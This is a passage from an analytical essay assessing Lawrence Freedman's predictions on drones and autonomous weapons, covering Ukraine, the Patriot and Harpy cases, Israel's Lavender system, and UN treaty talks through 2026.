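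Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept the requirement when it revised the directive in January 2023. The wording is broad and does not require a person to approve each attack. Müller also points out that a government can change such a policy whenever it likes. Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar line in 2022, when it opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. Freedman placed Britain on the "light-regulation side of the debate", lighter than the European Union.

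The Lords committee went further in its final report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It urged the government to keep human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use, and to lead efforts to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Control during design and testing addresses hidden weighting better than last-minute approval because it gives engineers time to find out what the software is responding to.

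### When a defensive weapon hits the wrong aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft, including a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base. Both of the Tornado's crew died. A British inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the jet as an enemy radar-homing missile. The American crew believed they were under attack and fired. Horowitz writes that nobody was personally held accountable for the system's malfunction.

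Under Freedman's distinction, this was a defensive decision, the kind in which he accepts a large role for machines. The problem also looked narrow, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft, and the computer's criteria for an enemy missile were broad enough to include one of them. The deaths left a responsibility gap even though the Patriot had a human crew, which supports Müller's claim that such gaps are not unique to robots. The case gives little reason to hope that a human in the loop will close them.

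Humanitarian law does not treat defence as a special case either. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence", so a crew defending itself must still take care to avoid harming civilians. Freedman told the committee that a state's right of self-defence makes no difference to how it may fight.

According to the Arms Control Association's review of Scharre's *Army of None*, the Israeli Harpy flies over a chosen area, searches for enemy radars and strikes them on its own. This is plainly an attack, but recognising a radar signal is about as narrow a task as a weapon can have. Freedman's two rules therefore conflict over the Harpy, as they do over the Patriot.

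| Weapon and task | Defence or attack | How narrow is the problem? | What Freedman's rules imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome against rockets | Defence | Narrow | Both allow the machine to decide |
| Patriot in a sky full of friendly aircraft | Defence | Wider than it looks | The defence rule allows it, the narrow-problem rule advises caution |
| Harpy against radars | Attack | Narrow | The narrow-problem rule favours it, the attack rule requires a human |
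| A drone searching for insurgents on its own | Attack | Wide | Both require a human to decide |

The narrow-problem rule better predicts whether a machine will make a mistake. The distinction between defence and attack is more useful for judging whether there is time to ask a person, since an attacker, unlike a ship under missile attack, can often wait. Freedman's practical reasons for keeping people in charge of attacks would weaken if machines became reliable at harder tasks. His phrase "however good the algorithms" suggests he would still want a person to decide, but he did not explain why.

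The answer also depends on what counts as the decision to attack. A person launches the Harpy and chooses the area, so Horowitz considers it much like other munitions, provided the person has enough information. But he notes that it will destroy a radar on the roof of a school as readily as one on a military base. The person who launches it can prevent that only by finding out beforehand what else is in the area.

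## Have Freedman's judgements held up in war and in treaty talks?

Freedman argued in the 2017 book that new weapons would not make war quick and decisive. In May 2023 he told the Lords committee that cheap, simple drones were gaining on sophisticated ones in Ukraine, and that no drone there was yet choosing its own targets. He also said that people would not let machines take offensive decisions on their own, and that he did not see a reliable arms control agreement in prospect. Events up to December 2026 support him on quick victories and, so far, on arms control, but give less support to his confidence that people will stay in charge of attacks.

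### Short wars and long ones

The best counterexample is the war of autumn 2020, in which Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in and around the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. Azerbaijan's Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed tanks, guns and air defence launchers, and many commentators credited them with the victory. The drones helped Azerbaijan win quickly, but it was already richer and had the larger army, much of the Armenian air defence dated from the Soviet period, and infantry still had to take the hill town of Shusha on foot.

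The war in Ukraine, by contrast, has been long and indecisive. Gardels recalls in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that most people expected Russia to conquer the country easily in 2022. Four years later the two sides were still fighting, by then with enormous numbers of drones. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries that its agents had moved deep into Russia, and hit strategic bombers at several air bases. It was one of the most successful surprise attacks of the war, but it did not end the fighting.

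Drones may even have slowed the fighting. Kingston (2025), who thinks they are transforming war, writes that they make it hard to concentrate troops and have produced largely stable front lines. According to Ferdiko's *Is Ukraine the future of war?* (2026), the front had become a "kill zone" 40 kilometres deep by March 2026. An attacker has to cross this zone under constant observation. Giorgi Revishvili, who writes the newsletter *Russia Analyzed*, presents a Russian argument that an army can now advance only after it has cleared the sky of enemy drones. If that is right, a side that wins the contest in the air could end the stalemate, so Ukraine does not prove that drones will always favour the defender.

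### Cheap drones

Freedman spotted the rise of cheap drones early. Foreign Affairs' *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025) is by regular visitors to Ukraine, who found a war of tanks, artillery and trenches on their first trip in September 2022. In summer 2023, only weeks after Freedman had spoken to the Lords, a Ukrainian drone commander told the visitors that a new weapon, the first-person-view drone, had begun to change the war. The operator of this small aircraft wears goggles that show the picture from its camera.

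Drone production then grew fast. *Ghost in the Machine* reports that President Zelensky wanted one million drones for 2024. Ukrainian technicians assembled some 3.5 million in 2025 and could assemble seven million in 2026, while American output was 300,000 to 400,000 a year. In June 2025 The Japan Times (2025) attributed over 70 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones, and Kingston gave about the same figure that October. These shares are estimates, since nobody can establish what hit every soldier, but even a much lower figure would make drones a central weapon of the war.

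Freedman was right that drones would become cheaper and more important. His other point, that they were becoming less sophisticated, has held up less well. Software costs little to copy once it is written, so a cheap drone no longer has to be simple. Ukraine now makes drones that fly up to 600 miles and navigate without satellite signals by comparing camera images with stored satellite images. The United States sent 10,000 Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East during its war with Iran in 2026. They use AI and cost about $14,000 each, less than the Iranian Shahed drones they are meant to destroy.

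### How jamming creates demand for terminal guidance

In February 2025 the Royal United Services Institute estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was one of the main reasons, but bad weather, faulty parts and inexperienced operators also contributed.

Most of these drones depend on a radio link, which the newsletter article *Drones! Drones! Drones! Part 1* calls the standard method of control. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. It usually stands close to whatever it protects, so the noise gets stronger as the drone approaches. Meanwhile, the operator's signal weakens with distance, and a hill or a line of trees may block it altogether once the drone descends. The operator therefore tends to lose control of the drone in the last few hundred metres, when even a small error means a miss.

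Terminal guidance covers this last stretch. While the picture is still clear, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, looks for the same shape in each new camera frame and steers the drone towards it. The drone no longer needs to send or receive anything, so jamming its radio link has no effect.

A person has still chosen the target, and the software only has to track it. An autonomous weapon has the much harder task of searching an area, identifying which things there belong to the enemy, and attacking one of them without human approval.

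In practice the difference between the two kinds of drone may be small. Both could use the same camera and processor, and a software update that turned one into the other would not change how the drone looked. Terminal guidance also takes away some control, because an operator who has lost the link cannot call off the attack if the vehicle's crew surrenders, just as gunners cannot call back a shell they have fired.

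Kingston expects human control to keep shrinking, mainly because people react more slowly than machines, and he says jamming is one reason armed forces are already investing in autonomous weapons. But the success of fibre-optic drones in Ukraine shows that jamming does not force an army to hand the attack over to software. Both sides have flown these drones since 2024. Each one unwinds a thin cable behind it, and a jammer cannot interfere with the signal in the cable, so the operator keeps control until impact. The cable does limit the drone's range and can snag.

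### Has a drone chosen its own target?

In 2023, Lord Fairfax asked Freedman whether any drone in Ukraine had identified a target and attacked it by itself. Freedman told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that this "just does not happen", because all the imagery showed operators. That is weak evidence, because a video of a drone diving onto a tank looks the same whether a person or a program picked out the tank.

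The best-known claim from before that date concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones had hunted down retreating forces there the previous year. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, as a weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not say that any Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode or that one had killed anybody, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to authorise each strike. Most headlines claimed more than the report shows, which is only that soldiers may have had an autonomous weapon with them.

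Later in 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker made a more direct claim, that its Saker Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*. The evidence is the company's own statement, and the company sells drones. In January 2024 the Russian manufacturer Kalashnikov unveiled Item-55, an attack drone that it described as autonomous and jam-proof, but the launch is not evidence that the drone has been used in an attack. Kingston writes that Ukraine ordered 10,000 fully autonomous drones in 2024. The order does not show how soldiers used them, and manufacturers often call a drone autonomous when it has only terminal guidance.

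It is still unclear whether autonomous weapons have been used in battle. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the risks had grown but had not confirmed any such use, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). Less than two weeks later Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) mentioned "growing reports" of it. No public evidence contradicts what Freedman said about Ukraine in May 2023, though it is quite possible that some unit has used an autonomous weapon since then and that outsiders cannot prove it.

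Freedman also looks too confident in his prediction about what people will permit. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes what Mykhailo Fedorov told the Guardian as Ukraine's deputy prime minister: "We strive for full autonomy". Ukraine is short of soldiers and fighting for survival, so it has strong reasons to accept risks that a committee in London would not.

Gaza raises a different problem for Freedman's prediction. Kingston reports that Lavender, an Israeli system that analyses intelligence data, identified as many as 37,000 people as targets. Israeli officers told the magazine *+972* in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that the system is only a database and that analysts check each target. If the officers' account is accurate, Freedman's prediction would be true only formally,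 because people took every offensive decision but software did most of the choosing.

### The dispute over a drone revolution

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues concluded in 2022 that drones had not revolutionised war. They described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which an aircraft must find its target before the defender finds the aircraft. Radar, missiles and jammers help the defender, and a slow drone that depends on a radio link is not especially good at hiding. In Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, they found that drones did well where air defences were old or badly organised. On this evidence, drones did not generally favour attackers or let weak states catch up with strong ones.

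The Carnegie Endowment takes the opposite view in a paper of April 2026, which says that the changes in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural shift in how wars are fought. The paper criticises Western officers and arms companies for dismissing these changes, citing remarks made in March 2026 by Armin Papperger, head of the German manufacturer Rheinmetall. It also says that Iran's drones have recently caused trouble for American and Gulf forces, in reply to the objection that Ukraine is a special case because neither side controls the air.

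Others take intermediate positions. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) describes the change as a tactical revolution but argues that the rapid spread of countermeasures leaves its strategic effect in doubt. Kingston thinks artillery is becoming obsolete. The Spectator Australia disagrees, arguing that the war in Ukraine has not shown that drones can replace artillery, armour and infantry, and that armies will need to combine drones with all three.

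Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a revolution. Calcara and colleagues were writing mainly about larger aircraft such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, and the war in Ukraine supports their argument, since the TB2 faded from the front once Russia had organised its air defences and jamming. Small drones have changed the fighting on the ground. They are so numerous that soldiers and vehicles near the front can hardly hide, and because both sides have them, the army that moves suffers more than the one that stays put. Freedman was right that drones would not give either side a quick victory. But they have transformed how armies fight, and his 2023 comment that new technology would not "transform every aspect of war" now seems an understatement.

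### First through the breach

Robert Work's remark about sending a robot first through a breach can be tested in the same way. He made it in November 2015, as American deputy defence secretary, so the ten years he allowed ended in November 2025.

The robots that met that deadline were Ukraine's, not America's. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and aerial drones. *Drones! Drones! Drones!* reports that on 13 April 2026 Ukraine took a Russian position with ground robots and drones alone, while its soldiers stayed behind their own lines. The article also says that the manufacturer Tencore delivered over 2,000 ground robots in 2025 and expected demand of about 40,000 in 2026. Ground robots mostly do work other than assaults, such as carrying ammunition, laying mines and bringing back the wounded.

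Work was therefore nearly right about what robots could do. But people steered the robots at Lyptsi from a distance, and an assault without soldiers was still unusual enough to make news. Forecasts about whole armies have been less accurate. *Ghost in the Machine* reports that in 2017 the British intelligence analyst John Bassett expected the American military to have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 it had 1.28 million people on active duty, and its main programme for mass-producing drones, Replicator, aimed to produce tens of thousands. General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces, suggested in 2020 that robots could make up a quarter of Britain's troops within a decade. That deadline has not yet passed. These results fit Freedman's view that hardware is easier to predict than what governments and armies will do with it.

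### What Freedman has written since 2024

Freedman returned to the idea of the quick victory in "The Age of Forever Wars", a 2025 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that governments keep planning for short wars and end up in long ones, and that they should prepare for long ones.

Freedman's most direct treatment of drones is *Is Ukraine winning the drone race?* (Freedman, 2026), published in April 2026. Six months earlier he had thought that Russia was ahead. An elite Russian unit was buying new drones, testing tactics and training operators, and it was attacking Ukrainian supply lines so methodically that Ukraine struggled to hold positions such as Pokrovsk. By April Ukraine appeared to have regained the lead. Russian military bloggers were complaining about its advantage and, according to an unconfirmed report, the Russian defence minister had told President Putin that the situation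 was "critical". Freedman asked whether the Russians were really panicking, wanted the Kremlin to overhaul its drone industry, or needed an excuse for a stalled offensive.

Freedman's emphasis changed in the essay. In 2023 he had called drone swarms a new way of doing what armed forces have always done, but in 2026 he wrote of "this new form of warfare" and asked what other countries should learn from it. He had earlier stressed how cheap drones were, and now gave more weight to their technical quality, including drones that soldiers can barely hear. But he still explained events as a duel between two sides that adapt to each other, and a lead that changes hands within six months is a good example of this. He also wrote that several drone races were going on at once, some closer than others.

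### The treaty talks

Freedman told the Lords committee that no arms control looked very promising. He pointed to landmines, which armies were laying in great numbers in Ukraine even though many governments had campaigned against them. He thought that "the steam has gone out" of much of the work on autonomous weapons, that technology would overtake whatever diplomats agreed, and that it would be difficult to bring in China, "let alone Russia". In his view, countries would have to restrain themselves and hope that others did the same.

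Support for new rules grew after he spoke. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, passed the first resolution on autonomous weapons that November. The full Assembly votes on resolutions about a month after the committee. These resolutions are not binding, but they show where governments stand.

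| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The totals for the full Assembly come from Podar's *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (2024) and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In autumn 2026 the committee passed another resolution with 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

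The few countries outside the majority matter because they include many of those most likely to build or face these weapons. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). China, India, Israel, Iran and Turkey abstained, as did Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states.

The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group finished three years of work there on 5 September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch welcomed the text's statement that the law requires human control and judgement.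 But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the final version covers only international humanitarian law. It leaves out ethics, the design and development of weapons, and any mention of whether a system is predictable or explainable. The result is close to the broad principles and existing law that Freedman had thought possible, but without the explainability he considered important.

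A conference of the treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the text. Partway through, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was then weakened. It began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on the last morning, 21 November, it had become a plan to "negotiate" an "instrument" of uncertain legal force. Russia still objected. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the result a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years. The International Committee of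 the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules.

Freedman was right about the outcome and about Russia. He did not foresee how many governments would press for a treaty, or mention that the United States might help to block one. Løvold, who favours binding rules, concludes that states will now have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, when they agreed a ban without Russia, China or the United States. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided to leave that treaty because they feared a Russian attack and wanted to be able to lay mines.
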